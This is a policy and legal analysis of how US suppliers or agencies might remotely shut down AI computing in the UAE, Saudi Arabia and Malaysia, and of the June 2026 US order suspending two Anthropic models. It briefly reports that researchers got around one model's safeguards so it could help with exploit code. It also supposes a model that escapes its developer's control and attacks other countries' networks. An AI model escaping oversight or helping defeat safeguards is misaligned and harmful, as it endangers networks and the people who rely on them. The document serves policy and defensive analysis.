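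Accounts of the overall damage differ. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), written two days after the strikes, called the disruption localized and limited. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), written in April when more evidence was available, said the effects were severe and cascading because the strikes had damaged several sites at once and defeated the usual backup arrangements. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that on 30 April Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months. Amazon had suspended the related billing and was urging customers to move out of the cloud region.

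A remote shutdown could be milder than the strikes, because it would leave the buildings intact and the supplier could restore service in hours if it wanted to. It could also be worse, because the customers who recovered in March did so by moving to Amazon's other sites with the company's help. If Amazon had cut them off, on its own or on Washington's orders, those sites would probably have been closed to them too. The strikes also hit general cloud services that banks and apps rely on, so they are poor evidence of what the UAE would lose if only its AI clusters stopped.

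The political effect reassured the suppliers. Iran was plainly to blame, and the UAE drew closer to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support for the American military operation as a reason for the July easing. In October an Nvidia executive said the company's plans for the region "have not changed", according to Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026). A host that lost the same services because of an American decision would have no outside enemy to blame.

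### Saudi Arabia: more machines under its own control

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and has the crown prince as its chairman. It has made two quite different kinds of deal.

Humain and Amazon are investing more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where Amazon will run the cloud and Humain will build and run Saudi models. The companies have not disclosed who will own the buildings or manage them day to day. Humain is also buying chips from Nvidia that it will own and operate itself, starting with 18,000 for a planned 500-megawatt cluster. Chavez considers this the strongest position of any host in the four deals. Amazon could stop the AI Zone through its control plane, while Humain's own cluster falls under Arrangement C.

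Humain plans to buy far more chips than it has approval for. In November 2025 the United States approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips for Humain, worth perhaps $1 billion, and the same number for G42. On the same day, according to Business Recorder, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000. It also plans to develop data centers with Elon Musk's company xAI, including one of 500 megawatts. By the Middle East Institute's ratio, 35,000 chips would fill about 70 megawatts of data center capacity, and 600,000 would fill about 1.2 gigawatts. Humain will need many more American approvals to buy that many, and a quarrel over a shutdown would put those approvals at risk.

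Saudi Arabia has made fewer known promises than the UAE. As of October 2025, neither Humain deal had a published agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42. The US and Saudi Arabia have since reached an AI partnership agreement, which Commerce cited when it approved the chips. Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not set them out. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them. The July easing applied only to the UAE.

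It is hard to tell how much Saudi public life already relies on this computing. Officials describe the Nvidia cluster as a sovereign asset for training national models for government, industry and universities. Most of the cluster is not yet in place, so a shutdown today would damage plans more than services. The March strikes provide little evidence about Saudi reliance, because Amazon's three Middle Eastern regions at the time were in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel.

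Saudi Arabia's alternatives resemble the UAE's. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have infrastructure in the kingdom, and Humain has its own Arabic language model, ALLaM. But both countries rely heavily on Nvidia for top-end chips, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, warns that turmoil at the company in November 2026 could complicate their plans. Calling a cluster a sovereign asset also creates a different expectation from the UAE ambassador's "all in". If the Saudi government had told its public that the machines were its own, it might find it harder to play down their loss.

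### Saudi data embassies

Saudi Arabia has also offered to host *data embassies*, which are data centers where the host agrees that another state's law governs some or all of the data or operations. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of its most important government databases under an agreement between the two countries.

The Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would extend the idea to commercial computing. The draft describes three types of hub. A "private hub" would serve a foreign government, under that government's law. In an "extended hub", a company would run a site for customers under the law of a foreign state that had agreed to this with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia would hold its customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign state.

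The consultation on the draft law closed in May 2025. It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has enacted the law since, so it is safest to assume that no Saudi data center operates under it yet.

If Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law were in force, which country's law governs a shutdown would depend on the type of hub. The United States could presumably switch off its own machines in a private hub under American law, and Saudi Arabia would have few grounds for complaint outside its agreement with the United States. In a virtual hub, foreign law would cover the customer's content, but whether the provider could stop the machines would still depend largely on its contract with the customer. Humain's own clusters fall outside both arrangements because they serve Saudi users. Ordinary Saudi law would apply to them, along with whatever conditions came with the chips.

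### Malaysia: many operators and few promises

Malaysia has no single campus or state-backed company on the scale of G42 or Humain. Most of its new data centers are in Johor, where land and power are cheaper than in Singapore. All three arrangements exist in Malaysia. Amazon and Microsoft serve local customers from cloud regions in the country. The Malaysian group YTL owns and operates Nvidia chips in Johor. Other chips mainly serve foreign customers, including the 36,000 that Reuters linked to ByteDance.

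The US Commerce Department currently enforces its worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips only for certain groups of countries, which do not include Malaysia, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and a few other places. According to Mondaq, a Chinese-headquartered buyer needs a licence even if it takes delivery in Malaysia. Malaysian and American buyers generally do not need one. Most chips in Malaysia have therefore arrived without the security and reporting conditions that the Gulf companies G42 and Humain accepted, so the US government has fewer written commitments to cite if it wants to justify cutting off a site.

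Malaysia has accepted controls on AI chips that leave the country. In July 2025, after US pressure to stop smuggling to China, its trade ministry began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. The ministry acted under Malaysian law and through its own officials. A chip that stays in Johor needs no permit to keep running.

Malaysia made wider promises in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. In return for lower tariffs, it agreed to align with some US restrictions imposed for economic or national security. Malaysian critics saw this as a loss of sovereignty. The agreement's status is doubtful. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Malaysia had been trying to reduce, and the agreement may never have taken effect. Even if it did, promises about cross-border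 trade would be a weak basis for shutting down computers inside Malaysia.

The local harm from a shutdown would vary widely by site. Closing an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region could affect Malaysian banks, companies and public offices much as the March strikes affected those in the UAE. If a supplier stopped chips that ByteDance uses, Malaysia might lose little more than rent, electricity sales and reputation. Malaysia also depends on some services that suppliers could withdraw without shutting down any machines there, such as the Google AI assistant that the government has offered to about 445,000 public officials.

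In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy AI servers with Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. Within about a day her office had withdrawn the remarks, and the trade ministry described the project as a private initiative. Malaysia was evidently considering a Chinese option but did not want to be seen choosing it while negotiating with Washington. An American shutdown would give it less reason to hold back.

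Malaysian officials have publicly discussed foreign control mainly as a matter of smuggling and trade, so their statements are little help in predicting what they would say about a remote shutdown. They would have reasons to avoid taking sides, because the country has both American and Chinese customers.

### What the licences and contracts allow

Few of the documents that would matter in a dispute are public, and the public ones mostly deal with other things.

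| Document | Is the text public? | Terms on stopping computing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | No | Unknown |
| US–UAE technology framework, 2025 | Official statements only | None announced |
| Conditions on the G42 and Humain chip approvals, 2025 | No | Unknown |
| US rule on the UAE, July 2026 | Yes | None for chips already delivered |
| Malaysian permit rule, 2025 | Yes | None; it covers chips leaving the country |
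| Standard contracts of US cloud companies | Yes | Immediate suspension in some cases |

American export law gives the government wide power over future chip deliveries. The Commerce Department can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. Chavez judges that licence conditions give Washington relatively little continuing control over how a host runs chips that have already arrived. The host's ownership of the site may matter more than those conditions.

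General Prohibition 10 of the export rules provides one indirect route. It bars companies from dealing with an item if they know that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. If G42 or Humain let a barred Chinese company use its chips, for instance, American suppliers might have to stop repairing and supporting those chips. The machines would then run down over months, which is too slow for an emergency. This route also requires a violation, which the host may not have committed.

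Standard cloud contracts come much closer to giving suppliers an emergency power. Under its contract, Amazon can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use threatens the security of the service, and can end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or a government request. Without such a reason, it must give at least 30 days' notice to end the agreement. Google's terms also allow it to suspend a customer immediately when the law requires it or to protect its systems.

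These clauses would cover many of these emergencies, but they bind only the customer that signed them. A small company in Kuala Lumpur probably has the standard terms. A ministry, or a firm as large as G42, has normally negotiated its own, perhaps with longer notice or a promise of continuity, and such contracts are rarely public. When the customer is a private hospital or bank, the host government may not have signed anything.

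### Whether accepting security conditions means accepting a shutdown

An American official defending a shutdown could argue that the host had foreseen it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted reporting duties to get chips, and the press expected the licences to include logging, audits and American inspections. Both countries also knew that American companies would run many of the machines. The UAE compares these safeguards with those on weapons and nuclear technology, over which the supplier keeps strong control.

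The nuclear comparison weakens this argument. American law requires civil nuclear cooperation agreements to state that the United States can demand its material back if the partner tests a nuclear device or breaks international safeguards. The UAE signed such an agreement in 2009, so both governments know how to write down a right of withdrawal and the events that trigger it. They have published no comparable terms for AI chips.

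The known conditions are also meant to address a different danger, that of chips and models reaching China or other unauthorised users. An emergency could begin with a fault in an American developer's own model, as the OpenAI incident of July 2026 did, even if the host had kept every promise. A government that had opened its clusters to American monitoring might then feel more wronged, because it had accepted the intrusion in order to be treated as trustworthy.

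The argument has some force for Arrangement B, where an American company operates the machines for local customers. A public body that signed a contract with a suspension clause has accepted that the service can stop, at least for the reasons listed. The argument is weakest for Arrangement C. Secret terms could change this assessment, and they would most likely be in the conditions on the November 2025 chips. But a secret term would be awkward to rely on in public, because the host's citizens would first learn of it when the machines stopped. Whether any of this amounts to consent in international law is a separate question.

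### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

The hosts also have to judge how long American policy will last. On 20 November 2026, President Trump announced that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centers in other countries. His government had eased chip exports to the UAE four months earlier, and the San Francisco Declaration had come only five days before. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from Trump's words.

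The threat went against what the Gulf states had been offering. Americans increasingly oppose data centers near their homes. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September by AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf, described Saudi Arabia and the UAE as positioning themselves to take some of the computing that was hard to site in the United States. In July, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) had reported the easing of exports as a sign of strengthening relations, and *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (Arab News, 2026) had presented the Gulf states as partners in the physical infrastructure of AI.

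Gulf commentators disagreed about what the threat meant. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treats it as a new policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty in Washington and trouble at Nvidia could give regional technology companies an advantage.

Both could be right at different times. A tax would not stop machines that are already running, and Trump may never impose it. But if American companies built less in the Gulf, G42 and Humain might own and operate a larger share of what remained, as long as Washington kept allowing them to buy chips. The hosts would then have less computing than they had planned, but American companies could switch off less of it.

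## International law: when a remote shutdown would wrong the host

A host government that loses computing will want to know whether another state has broken international law, because this affects what it can demand and how it may retaliate. Few rules of international law apply directly to companies, so the host has a claim only if another state is responsible for the shutdown and the shutdown broke an obligation that state owed the host.

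### The rules

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. The text, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), is not a treaty, but governments and courts treat most of it as customary law, the rules that states consistently follow and accept as binding.

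Under the Articles, a state is responsible for what its ministries, agencies and armed forces do. It is responsible for a private firm's conduct only in special circumstances, mainly when the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A cloud company's decision is not an act of the American government merely because the company has its headquarters in the United States.

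A host state has the right to regulate a data center on its soil because it has *territorial sovereignty*. Governments disagree about much of the law on cyber operations, but a UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025 reached consensus that a state has jurisdiction over the information technology on its territory (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*).

Sovereignty also limits where a state can enforce its laws. The nationality principle lets a state make rules for its companies abroad, but the state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An international court laid down that limit in 1927, in a dispute between France and Turkey. The United States can fine Microsoft at home for something the company did in Abu Dhabi, but it can't send marshals there to unplug the servers unless the UAE agrees. Much of the argument about remote disabling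 is about whether sending a command from Virginia is more like fining the company or more like sending the marshals.

The rule of *non-intervention* forbids a state from coercing another over matters that the other may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave the best-known statement of the rule in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. An unfriendly and damaging act breaks the rule only if it is coercive.

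### A firm suspends its own service

Suppose Microsoft finds a dangerous model running in its cloud region in the UAE and suspends the region on its own initiative. The UAE would have little basis for a claim against the United States unless American officials then adopted the decision. After students occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held that it had become an act of the Iranian state. If the US government announced that Microsoft's region would stay closed until American officials were satisfied, the UAE could similarly argue that the shutdown had become an act of the United States.

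The United States would reply that approving of a company's decision falls well short of adopting it. Iran's leaders had turned the occupation into state policy and used the hostages to press their demands, whereas a statement that Microsoft had acted responsibly would do neither. Even if the UAE won this point, it would still have to show that the shutdown broke a rule of international law.

If the United States is not responsible, the dispute falls under the contract and Emirati law, which may suit the UAE well. Its regulators can fine Microsoft or add conditions to the company's licence, and its courts can hear customers' claims. In the first days, though, the Emirati government might not know whether Microsoft had acted alone, and it would have few ways to check a US denial of involvement.

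### A government orders the firm to do it

The supplier state is responsible for a shutdown if it issues an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Issuing the order is an act of the state, and the firm carries it out on the state's instructions. In a 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then British attorney general, said that a state is responsible for a corporation it directs just as it would be for an armed group. It is much less clear that the order would break a rule of international law.

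The host would argue that the US government had used a company to enforce an American decision on machines in the host's territory, which its own officers could not lawfully do. The host could cite the common position that the African Union (2024) adopted on behalf of its 55 member states. In their view, a state may not enforce its authority on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, even if the enforcement causes no harm. That position would cover an emergency in which someone is misusing a model in the host's data center to attack other countries.

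The United States answers that it enforces its order at home, against its own company, as states do whenever they forbid exports. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ considered comparable measures by the United States, which had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and then imposed a full trade embargo. The court did not regard these steps as a breach of the rule against intervention, and it noted that a state need not continue trade relations unless a treaty requires it. But it found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship between the two countries, so a host with a suitable treaty would have a stronger case.

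The American answer seems strong when a company withdraws something of its own, such as a model it serves from the United States. It is weaker when the order makes an operator stop machines that a host company owns. The owner gave the operator access to run the machines, and could fairly say it never authorised the operator to switch them off for a foreign government. The answer is also weaker if Washington addresses its order to a subsidiary incorporated in the host state. Such a subsidiary is legally a local company, and the United States can't claim authority over it simply by calling it American.

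### A government agency disables a local company's machines

Suppose that an American agency breaks into a data center in Johor and stops chips that the Malaysian group YTL owns and runs. The agency's act is clearly an act of the United States. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 23*, one of a series of worked legal examples, treats an intelligence service as a state organ without discussion.

Malaysia would have a much stronger case here than it would after an order to an American firm. A foreign agency would have entered a system in Malaysia without permission and stopped a local owner from using its property, which looks very much like sending US marshals to do it in person. The best American reply is that no settled rule forbids a cyber operation merely because it crosses a border, and that this operation neither damaged anything nor coerced Malaysia. Whether that reply succeeds depends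 on a long-running dispute about sovereignty.

### Whether loss of function breaches sovereignty

Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments into three groups.

France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computers on another state's territory is unlawful. The African Union expressly rejects requiring a minimum level of harm. It argues that only the most powerful states could use such a threshold, because technical abilities are so unequal.

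Japan and most Western states accept sovereignty as a binding rule, but before finding a violation they look for physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function. They broadly follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. Its experts agreed that loss of functionality can be enough but disagreed on how serious it must be. Some thought that physical parts must at least need repair or replacement.

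That disagreement matters for AI chips. A chip that stops because its licence has expired needs no repair and works again when a new licence arrives, so under a strict version of the effects test, stopping it might not breach sovereignty. If the chip instead burned its internal fuses, as one proposed design would after physical tampering, the owner would have to replace it, and the breach would be fairly clear. A shutdown that disrupted a ministry's work could also qualify as interference with government, even if the supplier could easily reverse it.

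Britain takes the narrowest view. The UK Government stated in 2021 that the general concept of sovereignty does not provide a clear enough basis for a specific ban on cyber conduct beyond the rule of non-intervention. The United States has been vaguer. It accepts, according to Kurosaki, that a cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances", but it has not committed itself to a separate rule of sovereignty.

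Britain's broad reading of non-intervention still leaves room for a complaint. Braverman gave the example of a covert operation that coercively stops hospital computers from working. She also argued that coercion can include depriving a state of control over its own affairs, even without forcing it into a particular decision. An openly announced emergency shutdown aimed at stopping a model would differ from the hospital example. But if the supplier state kept the machines off until the host changed a policy, the shutdown would become coercive on almost any definition.

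The three views give different results for an agency that acts without the host's consent:

| What the agency does | African Union view | Effects-based view | British view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a server and copies its logs | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Stops a local firm's chips for a day, with no damage | Breach | Disputed | Probably no breach |
| Permanently disables the chips | Breach | Breach | Breach only if coercive |
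| Stops a hospital's computers | Breach | Probably a breach | Breach if coercive |
| Keeps a ministry's machines off to change the host's policy | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Most states reject the British view, according to Lawfare. *Cyber espionage and public international law* (2024) argues that the African Union's statement has made any harm threshold very hard to defend, and Kurosaki sees customary law moving the same way. But Kurosaki concedes that counting governments does not settle the matter, because custom also depends on what states do, especially those the rule affects most. The UN working group could not agree that sovereignty is a rule in its own right. If an agency disabled working chips, Malaysia would probably have the better argument, but it could not be sure of winning.

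Washington would also have to consider its own exposure. Kurosaki points out that the United States now treats its AI infrastructure as a national security asset, while its legal position makes it hard to call intrusions into that infrastructure unlawful. If a US official defended breaking into a data center in Johor, China could use the same argument after breaking into one in Virginia.

### What the three hosts have said

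The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia do not appear to have published detailed positions on these questions. Gronke and Steinbrecher list 37 states that had published national positions by mid-2026, and none of these three is among them. In August, an opinion article in The National (2026) was still urging Arab states such as the UAE to publish theirs.

Their public statements are general. The UAE Mission to the UN told the Security Council that states must respect sovereignty, non-interference and state responsibility in their use of cyber technologies. Saudi Arabia told the UN working group that international law applies in the digital world "in principle". Malaysia pressed for more legal training and for exercises based on imagined incidents. None of these statements indicates whether they think stopping a computer without damaging it breaches sovereignty.

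They could easily adopt an existing position. Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam, all close to Malaysia, have told the UN that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace and that violating it is a wrongful act. Arab states such as Egypt and Tunisia belong to the African Union. A host with nothing on record could adopt the African Union's wording on the day of the shutdown without contradicting itself, but it would then have to accept the same limits on its own agencies' operations abroad.

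### The host agreed beforehand

Under the Articles, the host state's consent would make the agency's act lawful, as long as the consent was valid and the act stayed within its limits. Suppose Malaysia had signed an agreement that let an American agency disable certain listed machines during an AI emergency, after calling a named official. If the agency made the call during such an emergency and disabled only those machines, Malaysia would have no claim.

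A host that regretted such an agreement would look for ways the agency had departed from its terms. Perhaps the agency never made the required call, or the shutdown reached a hospital that was not on the list, or the machines stayed off for a month after the danger had passed. The supplier state would answer that the host had accepted some disruption in advance, and that an emergency power would be useless if the host could object to every side effect. The supplier would have the stronger case only if the text were clear, because a state claiming consent has to show that the other state actually gave it.

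The consent also has to come from the state. If a company's contract lets its cloud provider suspend service, the provider has a defence to a contract claim, but the contract does not normally give a foreign government permission to act on the host's territory. G42 is a harder case because of its ties to the UAE's leadership, and American lawyers might argue that it signed with the government's authority. But no published term of its agreements allows a shutdown.

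A host can also approve a shutdown afterwards. Doing so waives its claim, and would let a friendly government close the matter without deciding whether the shutdown was lawful.

### Whether an uncontrolled AI system would excuse the shutdown

A state that has broken an obligation may still escape responsibility by pleading *necessity*. Under the text in the UN General Assembly's resolution, the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the wronged state. A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

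Suppose that the American agency stopped YTL's chips because a model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking other countries' networks from Johor.

**The peril must be grave and imminent.** An attack already under way on hospitals or power grids would meet this condition, but a forecast that the model might become dangerous probably would not. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube. The court accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain and not imminent. Early in an AI emergency, as in OpenAI's incident of July 2026, the evidence may be too weak to meet that standard.

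The shutdown must be **the only way** to avert the danger, which is the hardest condition for the United States to meet. Malaysia can cut the power to a building in Johor, so the agency would normally have to ask it first. The African Union holds that a state which knows of wrongful cyber activity on its territory must take all feasible steps to stop it. Not every government accepts this as a binding duty, but the American plea would be much stronger if the host refused to act or nobody could reach it in time. The shutdown must also help avert the danger, which it may not do if the model is running at twenty other sites that the agency can't reach.

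**The shutdown must not seriously harm the host's essential interests.** A shutdown limited to the chips running the model could meet this condition, but one that also disabled hospitals and government offices probably could not, even if the danger to everyone else was real. In the example site of 50,000 chips, stopping only the 28,000 that do no work for local customers would be far easier to defend than stopping them all.

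**No contribution to the danger.** The developer's carelessness does not automatically count against the American government, because the two are legally separate. It would count if the government had built the model, ordered the test that went wrong or directed the developer to remove safeguards. Lax regulation is a harder case. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, foreign investors sued over its emergency measures. One tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity partly because its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, while another excused Argentina for about 17 months of the same crisis. Lawyers for Malaysia would cite the first ruling and argue that the American government had let its companies build something they couldn't control.

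A narrow shutdown, made during an attack after the host had failed to respond, might therefore meet all four conditions, but a precautionary shutdown of a whole region probably would not. Necessity would excuse the shutdown only while the danger lasted, and the United States might still owe compensation for the losses. Other governments might not accept even this limited excuse, since the African Union has reserved its position on when a state may plead necessity in cyberspace.

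Governments don't always insist on these conditions when the danger is obvious. In 1967 the Liberian-registered oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, in international waters. After other efforts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil that was left. It offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. States might not protest a remote shutdown in an AI emergency either, if the attack was public and the shutdown worked. But a host state would have more reason to object than any state did in 1967, because the computers would be on its territory and its hospitals might depend on them.

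### What the host may do in return

The host can protest at any time. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call *retorsion*, such as expelling diplomats, refusing new permits or cancelling a planned investment that it is not yet legally bound to make. It does not have to prove that anyone broke the law, so it can take these steps even when a firm acted alone.

If another state has broken the law, the host can demand that it stop and make reparation. Reparation would mean restoring the service, paying for losses that restoration does not cover, and perhaps apologising. The Articles also allow the host to seek a promise that the state will not do it again, which the host might care about most. Getting a court to order any of this would be difficult, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general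 acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it.

A *countermeasure* goes further. It is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that the host takes to make the other state comply. It doesn't have to involve computers. In 1978, France stopped an American airline's passengers from leaving their plane in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London, and the United States moved to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the American response as proportionate.

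The limits are considerable:

- The host must be answering a wrongful act by a state, and must direct its response at that state.
- It must first demand that the other state comply, and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- Its response must be proportionate, as reversible as possible and aimed at compliance, not punishment.
- It must stop once the other state has complied.
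- It may not use force or violate the other state's embassy.

If the host also suspended a treaty as a countermeasure against an American order that later turned out to be lawful, the host would itself be in breach. This risk makes countermeasures unattractive after an order to an American firm, because the law on such orders is the least certain.

The host probably could not lawfully respond with military force, because only an armed attack would justify force in self-defence. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03*, about an operation against a power grid, concludes that a lack of destructive effects counts strongly against calling such an operation an armed attack. A shutdown that led to deaths in hospitals would be harder to classify, but even then the host would have to show that it needed force to stop the harm.

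### Seizing the machines

A host state angry about losing its computing might take the machines. Its authority over its own territory allows it some steps toward that. Police can secure a site as evidence, regulators can inspect it, and a court can freeze assets while customers pursue their claims.

Customary law allows a state to take foreign property permanently only if it does so for a public purpose, without discrimination, through a fair procedure and with compensation. Taking only American machines to punish Washington would probably be discriminatory and lack a public purpose, and compensation for tens of thousands of advanced chips would be very expensive.

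The host might call the seizure a countermeasure. Holding the chips until the United States restored the service might qualify, because the host could give them back, but selling them or handing them to a Chinese company could not. The owner might also have rights of its own. When Mexico taxed drinks sweetened with corn syrup, three groups of American investors sued, and Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against American breaches of their trade agreement. Two tribunals held that a dispute between governments could not take away an investor's own rights. The third accepted the defence in principle but found that Mexico had not met its conditions.

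Those investors could rely on a treaty. As of 2025, the United States had no bilateral investment treaty in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, so an American firm would have to bring a claim under its contract, or under a treaty between the host state and another country through which it had invested. Otherwise it would need its own government to take up the claim.

Seizure could be pointless as well as unlawful, because many of the machines in a host state belong to local firms or to companies from third countries. Taking a British or Singaporean firm's chips would not retaliate against the United States. If Malaysia seized the chips linked to ByteDance, it could start a dispute with China.

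### How the host would word its complaint

A host government can use existing legal categories to object to a shutdown, and its choice would probably depend on who had acted. If a firm suspended its own service, the host would talk about broken contracts and an unreliable supplier. If the US government had ordered the suspension, the host would likely call it "extraterritorial", which lets it object to American law reaching into its territory without having to prove a breach. If an agency had intruded directly, the host would say its sovereignty had been violated. A host that had agreed to some kind of shutdown would complain that the supplier had exceeded the terms.

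Even a friendly host has a legal reason to reserve its rights in writing. Under the Articles, a state can lose a claim by waiving it or by staying silent for so long that it appears to have accepted what happened. A short diplomatic note would take little effort and need not become public, so it would be a reasonable first move for a government that wanted its service back without a quarrel.

The host's response would then be a political choice, because international law permits countermeasures but never requires them. In August 2026 the UAE's Cyber Security Council announced that it had stopped organised attacks on the country's aviation, energy and education sectors, the third such campaign made public this year. It did not say who was behind them. The National's article attributes this silence to the legal difficulty of accusing a state, though diplomatic caution could explain it just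 as well. If Washington itself announced a shutdown, the UAE could not avoid the issue by leaving the responsible state unnamed.

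## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models and how governments responded

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and the company took both offline worldwide. Anthropic named the US government the same evening, so it was clear which state was responsible. Allied governments complained, mostly mildly, and some asked Washington for exemptions, but there is no public sign that any retaliated. The episode most resembles the mildest kind of remote disabling, the withdrawal of a model, because the order did not shut down a host state's data center.

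### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

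Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports that Fortune (2026) summarises. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. With immediate effect, it barred all foreign persons, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. It told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models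 would stay available.

The worldwide withdrawal may have been what Washington wanted. A Wall Street Journal reporter's post, copied on the site Backlist, describes a call in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the company could not keep the model available. Lutnick reportedly replied, "That's the point." The account is second-hand, but it fits an official's statement to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

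The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained blocked. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

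The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, though some accounts say 30 June. Foreign organisations regained Mythos 5 more slowly, because Anthropic was still working out with the government which partners abroad could have it.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's side came mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the result could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

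Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

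Anthropic considered the danger minor. It said on 12 June that the letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few simple, already known flaws. Other companies' public models could find the same flaws without any trick. By 30 June Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with the government and disclosed that in one case, which its first statement had left out, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

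Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often than before. It also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

Katie Moussouris, an outside cybersecurity specialist, sided firmly with Anthropic after reading the Amazon research, concluding that the export controls were harming American security. Her review was not independent, because Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper. The think tank CEPA describes the supposedly dangerous request as little more than asking the model to fix some code, which defenders do every day. Officials may also have had secret information, but the public evidence favours Anthropic on the technique Amazon reported. That evidence is less informative about what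 other techniques might have done.

Foreign governments, such as those of Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, also had reason to ask whether they were losing a service because of a cyber threat or because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order.

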